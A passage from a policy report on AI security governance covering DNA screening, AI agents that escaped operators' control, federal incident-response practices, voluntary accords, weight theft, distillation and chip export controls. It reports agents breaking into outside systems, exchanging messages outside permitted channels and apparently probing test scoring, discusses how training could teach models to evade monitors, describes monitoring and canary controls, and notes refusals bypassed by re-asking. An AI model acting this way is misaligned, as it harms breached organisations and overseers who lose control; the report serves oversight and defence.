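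The House also has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two into a law that covers every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer and requires the Commerce Department to issue rules within a year. It hopes for a vote early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. California has considered a similar requirement in Assembly Bill 1864, but Gammack fears that customers could easily avoid rules that differ from state to state.

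These proposals have unusually wide support. The open letter of June 2026, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Life scientists, former White House officials and the heads of the AI companies signed it. DNA suppliers that already screen would benefit from a law that bound their competitors. The AI companies could also support the proposals easily, because the cost would fall on the DNA industry. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they would accept similar rules for their own models.

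### Can screening keep up with AI?

Screening software works best when a dangerous sequence resembles one already in the database. AI design tools can change a protein's sequence while trying to preserve what the protein does, and software that looks for resemblance may then miss it. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in *Science* in which some AI-redesigned sequences got past the software in computer-based tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous if anyone made them. They warned the screening companies, which wrote and distributed fixes before the study appeared.

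The episode went well because the people who found the weakness reported it. It also means that NIST has to verify screeners more than once. NSTM-6 requires a review of the policy at least every four years, which is slow compared with AI development, so the policy's effectiveness will depend largely on how often NIST updates the list and repeats its tests. NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding".

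Design is getting easier in other ways. Hindustan Times also reports that scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect only bacteria. Separately, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. But if automated laboratories become easy to hire, a novice's lack of practical skill will matter less, and companies that offer them will need to check their customers as DNA suppliers do. Sentinel Bio has started a programme on this problem.

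Gronvall supports screening but calls it only one tool among many, partly because people can alter DNA without ordering a new sequence. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness. These would reduce the damage from an outbreak whether it began with an attacker, a laboratory accident or an animal, so they would be useful even if AI turned out to give attackers little extra help.

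### Britain, the European Union and suppliers abroad

Britain published screening guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to check both orders and customers. The guidance is voluntary, so it lacks the financial penalties of NSTM-6. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening mandatory for suppliers. The Act would cover private buyers, as the bills in Congress would, but the European Parliament and the member states had to approve it before it could become law.

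American screening rules may affect DNA suppliers in other countries before those countries pass their own laws. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign companies may adopt screening without any treaty, to keep their access to American customers. The incentive is strongest for suppliers that sell to American universities and weakest for those that sell only in their own countries. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. A buyer whom one country's companies refuse can look for a supplier in another.

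Screening DNA orders does not protect against a government that wants a biological weapon, because a state laboratory can make its own DNA. To prevent state weapons programs, countries rely on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which came after the United States renounced such weapons in 1969. The convention has no inspectors to check that its members comply.

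## What do states do about AI systems that escape their operators' control?

DNA screening and vetted access protect against people who would misuse AI, but they do little about an AI agent that breaks its operator's limits without being told to. An agent is a model that can use software tools, such as a web browser, to work through a task in many steps. In 2026, agents being tested at American companies broke into other organisations' systems. The US government has since published guidance for operators, obtained a pledge from six companies and set up a task force, but by early December it had not made any of the new safeguards compulsory.

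### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented attack took place between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. METR investigated separately and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

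Other disclosures followed. On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of these models had run on 15 systems. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

Companies often disclosed such events weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

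The administration knew about the problem by early August. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that officials and companies were secretly working on safety measures and that lawmakers were criticising the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. At the end of the month, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating several AI companies. The first public attempt to say what operators should do differently came in October.

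### What counts as a control incident?

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and they define the agent's task or keep people in charge of it. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

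"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed and trace it to the criminal's command.

In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target. The July attack was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI. But a control incident need not involve hacking or harm any outsider. The agencies' examples include an agent that makes payments, contacts outsiders or moves machinery without permission. This broad definition is useful because a government would want to hear about some events that no hacking law covers. For example, the new White House task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa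 applications.

One weakness of the definition is that the agencies left a scale of severity for future work, so each company currently decides whether an action was "significant" enough to count. Another is that the definition depends on what the operator wanted. If the intelligence service in the earlier example orders Halyard to break into a neighbour's telephone network, the break-in is not a control incident, however much damage Halyard does. The practices address system control and don't limit what a government may tell its own agents to do.

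### What operators are asked to do

The agencies were thinking mainly of agents that the public never sees. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying that the guidance is particularly for "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". Developers remove safeguards during some tests to find out what a model can do, so the most dangerous version of a model may exist months before its release. A rule that applied only at release would come too late for an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

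The ten practices fall into five stages. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them all:

- Prepare: give each agent only the access that its task requires, restrict its network connections to an approved list, and build a way to stop it quickly. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often. They should assess the risk before each run, or before a group of similar runs, and go ahead only if senior leaders accept it.
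- Detect: monitor the agent's reasoning and outputs as well as the computers and networks it uses. Keep the agent away from the monitors and their logs, and place "canaries", which are hidden alarms, where an agent would set them off only by leaving its permitted area.
- Respond: shut down the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, and preserve the evidence, including the model weights and records of the agent's reasoning. People should verify the key facts and check them with models from a different family.
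- Recover: rebuild from a clean copy, and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Record how much risk remains and who decided to accept it.
- Report: tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. Meet any legal duty to report, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA. Tell the public where appropriate, as early as feasible.

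Some of these requests match what went wrong in July. METR found the OpenAI agents communicating outside their intended channels, which the agencies ask operators to prevent. The agencies also want companies to investigate similar agents after an incident, in case others took part or the same control failed elsewhere.

The practices are voluntary, but a lawyer's article in the National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably. It also predicts that the definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A company that kept no record of its agents' actions might then have to explain to a court why it ignored published government advice. No case has yet tested these predictions.

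### Misalignment as a security problem

Security staff can respond to a misaligned agent without knowing why it misbehaved. They can cut its network access, withdraw its passwords and examine the logs, much as they would with a human intruder. They also assume that an agent will look for gaps, whatever its developer believes about its character, which discourages wishful thinking. Companies and agencies already employ people with these skills, which is a large advantage when the problem is urgent.

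Ordinary incident response doesn't fit agents perfectly, however. NIST began studying this before the summer's attacks, at a workshop on 14 May with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, records their views. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they pointed out that an agent may be using several tools and online services at once, so disconnecting one computer may not stop it. Investigators may also fail to reproduce an incident, because a model can behave differently when given the same task again. Participants also warned that an agent's failure may unfold faster than people can react.

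An AI system can also do harm without any breach of security. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* gives incorrect outputs and unsafe decisions as examples. If a hospital's AI agent were allowed to change drug doses and recommended a fatal one while staying within its permissions, a security team would find no intruder and no forbidden action. NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

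The security approach also does little to examine the training that produced the behaviour. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. A stronger barrier could stop the next agents from reaching Hugging Face without removing that tendency, and the same model might show it again where barriers are weaker. Researchers would also want to know which tasks and rewards encouraged the tendency, and whether further training had removed or only hidden it.

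The agencies do address training once, under the heading "training-safe recovery". They ask developers to recover from an incident in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. Suppose an agent in training gets a high score by entering a forbidden system. If its developers keep that score, they reinforce the break-in. If they punish only the break-ins their monitors catch, the model may learn to avoid the monitors. The safest course may be to return to an earlier copy of the model and change the task, though that would discard the training done since.

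The practices also call for evidence that could help researchers look for causes, such as intermediate copies of the model from different points in training. Companies' voluntary reports should explain the unsanctioned actions. But no practice requires a developer to fix the cause before it resumes work. Senior leaders may judge the remaining risk acceptable and restart a model that still tends to break out, provided the barriers around it have improved.

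### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two and a half weeks before the agencies published their practices, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg among those who attended. Microsoft and Amazon, which build AI models and run large data centres, did not sign.

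According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the signatories promised to set up internal controls that track what their models can do, create teams to run the controls, work with independent auditors, and form an independent committee to oversee the teams. The controls are to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended behaviour by the models.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump calls it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Vice President Vance said at the time that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

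The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the six companies to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House's statement, and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, a Brazilian report, adds some details:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
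| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls, including controls to keep models from entering systems "in unexpected ways" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the trial with biology novices. They also stressed the need for standards for auditing their controls. These are urgent because the auditors are due to start a month before the companies must set even minimum standards. An auditor who arrives in December may have little to audit against except the company's own description of its work.

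Companies pay their auditors in finance too, but US law requires large public companies to have their accounts audited, accounting standards determine what the accounts must show, and a public body inspects the auditors. The accord has none of this yet. The published commitments also don't specify whether an auditor who found a serious failure would tell the government, the public or only the company.

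### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies.

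The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. From that date, it has 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The deadline therefore falls on about 12 February 2027, after the dates the companies have agreed to. If the companies miss those dates, the force will know before it finishes its recommendations.

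At the same meeting the force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning those with both civilian and military or harmful uses;
- "model control and accountability".

Within the force, Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a group on the accord, and Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

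CISA is not part of the task force, as Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. That is odd, because CISA collects reports of cyberattacks on American infrastructure and helped write the October practices. Under those practices, information about control incidents goes to NIST and the NSA, while Michael's system will belong to the Pentagon's side of the government. A company with an escaped agent could therefore have several places to report to, and there might be no single agency with all the information.

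The choice of recipients also matters because a detailed account of how an agent broke into a company would help the NSA's defenders but also describe an ability that the agency's own attackers, or a military command, might want. Neither the practices nor the accord limits an agency to using such a report to make systems safer.

The task force might eventually hand part of its work to the industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let company leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees such an organisation for American stockbrokers. That organisation can fine its members and expel them from the business, and the commission approves its rules. An AI version without such powers, or without a regulator above it, would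 be little more than another accord.

### Relief from liability

In October the force's leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but did not specify a penalty. A month later they offered relief from penalties instead.

On 12 November the force recommended that federal agencies treat companies more leniently after cyber incidents, so that more companies would report them. It proposed that agencies limit liability for 12 months, with a possible extension, according to Shorouk's Arabic account of Bloomberg's reporting. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the standards agencies use to decide when to act might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

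Reports differ on who would benefit. Shorouk's account says the purpose was to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, goes further, saying the task force wants agencies to spare AI companies whose models carry out attacks. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies that suffer attacks because AI has overwhelmed their defences, and quotes the task force as referring to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". This wording fits attack victims much better than model developers. CNA's account of the meeting also mentions protection for infrastructure providers.

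In the July attack, relief for victims would have helped Hugging Face, and relief for developers would have helped OpenAI. There is a good argument for helping victims, because AI has made attacks faster. Carol Tomé, the chief executive of the delivery company UPS, said in *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026) that her staff might once have taken seven days to fix a flaw, which is now too long. Punishing companies that are still adjusting would give others a reason to keep quiet. But companies that expect no penalty have less reason to hurry, so relief could also weaken their efforts to harden their systems. Relief for developers is harder to defend because, although it might produce more reports, it would also reduce the penalty for losing control of an agent.

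Either version would have limits. The force can ask agencies to hold back, but it cannot stop private lawsuits. Legal experts have said victims could sue an agent's developer, the company that deployed the agent, or the company the agent breached. Ferguson sits on the force and chairs the FTC, which is investigating AI companies, so he may have to decide whether the force's advice applies to his own cases.

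### Should cooperation be voluntary?

Supporters of voluntary cooperation can argue that it is much faster than legislation. The agencies published their practices about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, and the companies are due to hire auditors by the end of the year. In 2022 Congress passed a law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the rule that puts it into effect was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. A rule written in 2022 would also not have covered the incidents of 2026, because few people then expected an AI agent to be the source of an attack.

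Confidentiality has advantages too. A full public account of how an agent escaped could help another agent do the same. Companies may also tell officials about near-misses that they would never announce to customers. For decades, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and they usually avoid a penalty if the violation was unintentional. But the system does not cover accidents, which airlines must report and public investigators examine. The aviation example therefore supports confidentiality for near-misses more than leaving serious incidents to the companies.

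The main argument for independent oversight is that a company has reasons to play down its own failures or not report them. Steve Cahillane, the chief executive of Kraft Heinz, said at the same conference as Tomé that AI needed better oversight rather than self-policing. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted rules for AI like those for toys, aviation and shipping. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) also argues for independent oversight after the breakouts, and observes that governments now view advanced AI as a strategic national asset. That makes the government a less reliable overseer, because officials who want American companies to stay ahead of China, and who buy those companies' products, may not want to publicise the companies' failures or halt their work.

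The record of disclosure mostly supports the case for oversight. Companies were free to report incidents promptly throughout the summer, but several did not, and outsiders found some of them first. OpenAI told British MPs in October that more might come to light, which suggests that the companies themselves do not think the list of known incidents is complete.

But the Hugging Face case also shows how well voluntary cooperation can work. METR could investigate in detail, and its findings were public about six weeks after the attack. The summer's delays came before the accord and the joint practices, so they do not show how well the new arrangements will work. Future incidents will provide a fairer but incomplete test, because outsiders cannot distinguish a system in which companies report more incidents in confidence from one in which they report nothing.

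A legal duty to report would also have had limits, because a company cannot report behaviour by its agents that it has not noticed. The 72 hours in the 2022 law begin when an organisation reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. If a similar duty had applied to AI developers in July, OpenAI's 72 hours would have started on about 20 July, a week after the attack ended. An outside inspector could check a company's monitoring before an incident.

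Congress is considering a narrower measure, a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. Like the federal policy on DNA screening, it would use the government's power as a customer and leave out companies that do not sell to it. It would probably cover several of the biggest developers, but not a foreign laboratory whose agents escaped into American networks. The United States has only diplomacy for that case, including the channel for AI incidents that it agreed on with China in September.

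## How long can a capability be kept from rivals and criminals?

American safeguards matter less if the same capability soon appears in a foreign laboratory or on a criminal's own computer. Rivals and criminals can steal a model's weights, train another model on its answers, develop an equally capable model independently, or download one with published weights. A government that wants to deny them the capability has to slow all four routes, because a rival needs only one. Restricting a model to vetted users, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, makes some of these routes harder but closes none permanently.

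### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole capability at once, without paying for training. The thief can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor how people use the stolen copy.

RAND (2024) set out a scheme for judging how well a company protects its weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop:

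| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

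The requirements rise steeply. At SL2, a company keeps its weights on servers, not laptops. At SL3, staff can use them only through software that makes copying difficult, and at SL4, special hardware limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight independent layers of security and a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving users. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

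Limits on outgoing data work because frontier models are large. A thief could copy two terabytes of model weights in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If hardware limited the connection to one megabit per second, copying would take about six months, giving a security team far longer to notice. But a busy service may need a higher limit to answer its customers. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits could be effective without harming legitimate use. They disagreed even more about the top two security levels. Some believed that SL3 would stop anyone, while others believed that nothing would seriously hinder a determined major power.

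Companies say little about which level they have reached. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had built its security programme to guard against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). That covers every kind of attacker on RAND's list, but designing a programme to guard against states doesn't mean it can stop them. Anthropic was more specific in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protection for Claude Opus 4. It aimed to stop most thieves, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

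Other evidence suggests that even basic security measures are not universal. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, which would fall short of SL2. A proposed standard for the highest level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026. It cites US government rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence and for shielding equipment whose stray emissions could reveal data.

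No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. Weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 someone posted a Meta model online after the company had shared it with researchers, and in early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked one of the French company's models. In both cases the leak came from people who had legitimate access to a copy, so vetted release is safer when users send questions to the developer's servers than when they receive the weights.

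### The recording device at OpenAI

In the bugging case that Clayton cited, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors accused him of planting a recording device that was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television, according to *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The Times of Israel. According to the criminal complaint, cameras recorded him near the room nearly a dozen times in September, though he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI alleges that he planned to plant more devices.

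These are allegations, and his lawyer had not commented when the first reports appeared. The complaint does not explain what he wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

If the allegations are true, the case shows a limit of weight security. A microphone can record an engineer explaining how to train a better model, even though it cannot copy two terabytes of weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scheme to this kind of know-how. They point out that some ideas fit into a short conversation, a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen. Their main remedy is to compartmentalise the research so that few people know all of it.

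At its strictest, compartmentalisation might require a company to isolate its buildings, investigate its staff closely, and restrict remote work, travel and communication. Researchers who cannot discuss their work with colleagues will probably make slower progress. A government that wants secrecy to stay ahead may therefore have to give up some of its lead to protect the rest.

The arrest is also some evidence that security measures can work. OpenAI found the device because a team was already searching its offices for surveillance equipment. But the engineer had allegedly planted it a few days earlier, in a room without a camera, and nobody outside the investigation knows what it recorded.

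### Learning from a model's answers

When a company sells access to a model, other developers can imitate it without entering the company's network. In a process called distillation, they send the model large numbers of questions and train their own model on its answers. RAND counts distillation among the 38 forms of theft it lists, although each request can look like ordinary use.

The main countermeasure is to monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and limit each account's use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If those figures are right, each account had fewer than 700 exchanges on average, which a busy customer could easily reach. A limit on each account would have done little, so Anthropic had to recognise that thousands of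 accounts were coordinated, which it did only after the companies had allegedly collected the answers.

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much capability distillation transfers from one model to another, and it may transfer some skills better than others. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it was the strongest open-weight model they had tested at offensive cyber tasks, but it was far behind the leading American models. One set of tasks used 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine to test how far a model could get towards a working attack, and Kimi K3 failed at the hardest levels.

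The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is plausible because a copier can train only on the answers a model gives. If Claude refuses to write an attack on a browser, an imitator cannot learn from the refusal how to write one. Safeguards against misuse could therefore also slow the copying of dangerous skills, even while ordinary programming ability spreads quickly. But weaker independent training would produce the same gap, and the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

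### Denying rivals the chips

A foreign company can also develop a capable model without copying anyone, so the United States tries to limit the computing power such companies can use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export controls on advanced AI chips, which began to restrict sales to China in October 2022.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. It announced the withdrawal in May 2025 and made it formal in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that this also removed the rule's general export control on model weights. Officials can still use export law against a particular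 model, as the June directive on Claude Fable 5 showed.

In December 2025 Trump also agreed to let Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sell its H200 directly to approved Chinese customers. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on 20 November 2026 that this was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him saying that China had placed few orders and was trying to develop its own chips. Licensed sales therefore seem to have added little to China's computing power so far, though Bessent gave no figures. The small number of orders may also mean that China no longer wants to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

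Chinese companies could meanwhile rent American chips in other countries without importing any. On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule against this, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Its main provisions are:

- **Overseas data centres.** A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will consider each application individually.
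- **Existing customers.** A data centre that already provides that much power to such a company has 90 days to obtain a licence, which means until about 17 February 2027.
- **Countries where chips may be diverted.** Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless they are for companies with headquarters in the United States that meet reporting requirements.
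- **Exemption.** Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, do not count.

The rule is also meant to stop suppliers from ignoring signs of forbidden use. In *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, the law firm Katten (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to disclose information about its customers, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The rule also covers customers in third countries who train models for Chinese companies.

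The BIS rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' computing capacity. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. RAND estimated that GPT-4 needed thousands of chip-years, so 750 chips are too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but they could run a finished model for many users. BIS adds together the chips at linked data centres, so a company cannot stay under the limit by splitting a training run between them. But separate copies of a finished model can run in data centres that aren't linked, so the rule may hinder training much more than use.

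Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little outsiders know, but even the lowest figure is more than ten times the new rule's threshold.

The best-known recent case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that Megaspeed says it obeys the law. Bessent said that four agencies wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department had not done so. The disagreement may explain why BIS (2026) unusually announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed its release. A control may do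 little if the department that enforces it is reluctant to act.

A lead of years in chips can shrink to a lead of months in AI models. Bessent thought that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, but its models are much closer to the frontier. Chinese developers may have closed part of the gap with imported, rented or smuggled chips, and part with distillation or better methods. Export controls may still have slowed them, but nobody knows how capable Chinese models would be if American chips had been freely available.

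### Downloading an open-weight model

Most criminals cannot train a frontier model or break into a company that has one, but they can download one if its weights are published. The main countermeasure is to test a model before release and withhold the weights if it is too dangerous. A government can require this only of developers under its jurisdiction, and Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models.

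In July 2026 Britain's AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models with similar results. It estimated that the open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

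The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, including finding flaws in software and some cryptography. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier, at every level of difficulty from novice to expert. The 7-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and had not been a leading cyber model even at release. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's model on long attacks.

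AISI's estimate has other limitations:

- The researchers did little to bring out the open-weight models' full ability, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.
- They used few simulated networks, so their evidence on long attacks is weaker. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the intruder.
- GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances AISI had seen. The estimate does not predict how long open-weight models will take to match those.
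- The tests covered only cyber capabilities. They are no guide to when open-weight models will catch up in biology, where federal DNA screening rules will not apply in full until October 2027.

The later result for Kimi K3 makes the third limitation more important. If the best open-weight model is still far behind, the lag may have grown since the spring, but the test measured the gap in scores, not months.

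Once an open-weight model catches up, it also makes attacks cheaper. A full run of the 32-step attack cost about $85 with either of the Claude Opus models, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the researchers got around this by asking again.

### What happened when encryption was a munition

The United States has tried before to restrict the export of something that people can copy. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. Many sold foreign customers a weaker version with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher used borrowed computers to search for the key to a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser, and found it in eight days.

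Strong encryption had already spread. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. His supporters later printed the program's source code in books, which the export rules did not restrict, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the working program from them. The government relaxed the controls in stages and lifted most of them in January 2000.

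For most of the decade, the controls left ordinary users outside North America with weaker browser encryption than Americans had, which presumably helped American intelligence agencies. But determined people could still get strong encryption, including the criminals and spies the government most wanted to stop. The controls also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick some modern browsers into using them, which put Americans at risk too.

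The PGP precedent applies most directly to open-weight models, which anyone can download and share, and less well to closed ones. PGP's code fitted into books and the program ran on a home computer, whereas a frontier model may take up terabytes and need expensive chips. Zimmermann also wanted everyone to have his program, while a company that guards its weights has a commercial reason to keep them secret. Keeping a closed model from rivals and criminals is therefore more likely to succeed than keeping encryption from them was, as long as no comparable open-weight model exists.

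### A delay of months and repairs that take years

The value of a delay depends on how long the defence takes. For an ordinary software flaw, 4 to 7 months can be plenty, because engineers can often write a repair within days, but many organisations are slow to install it. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. The attackers began by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a repair became available.

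Replacing encryption takes much longer. Suppose that in December 2026 a closed model finds a practical way to forge a common digital signature, and that an open-weight model can do the same 4 to 7 months later. Criminals could then start forging signatures sometime between April and July 2027. The June 2026 executive order gave federal agencies until 2031 to replace signatures in their most important systems. If that means the start of 2031, criminals would have the capability 42 to 45 months before the deadline.

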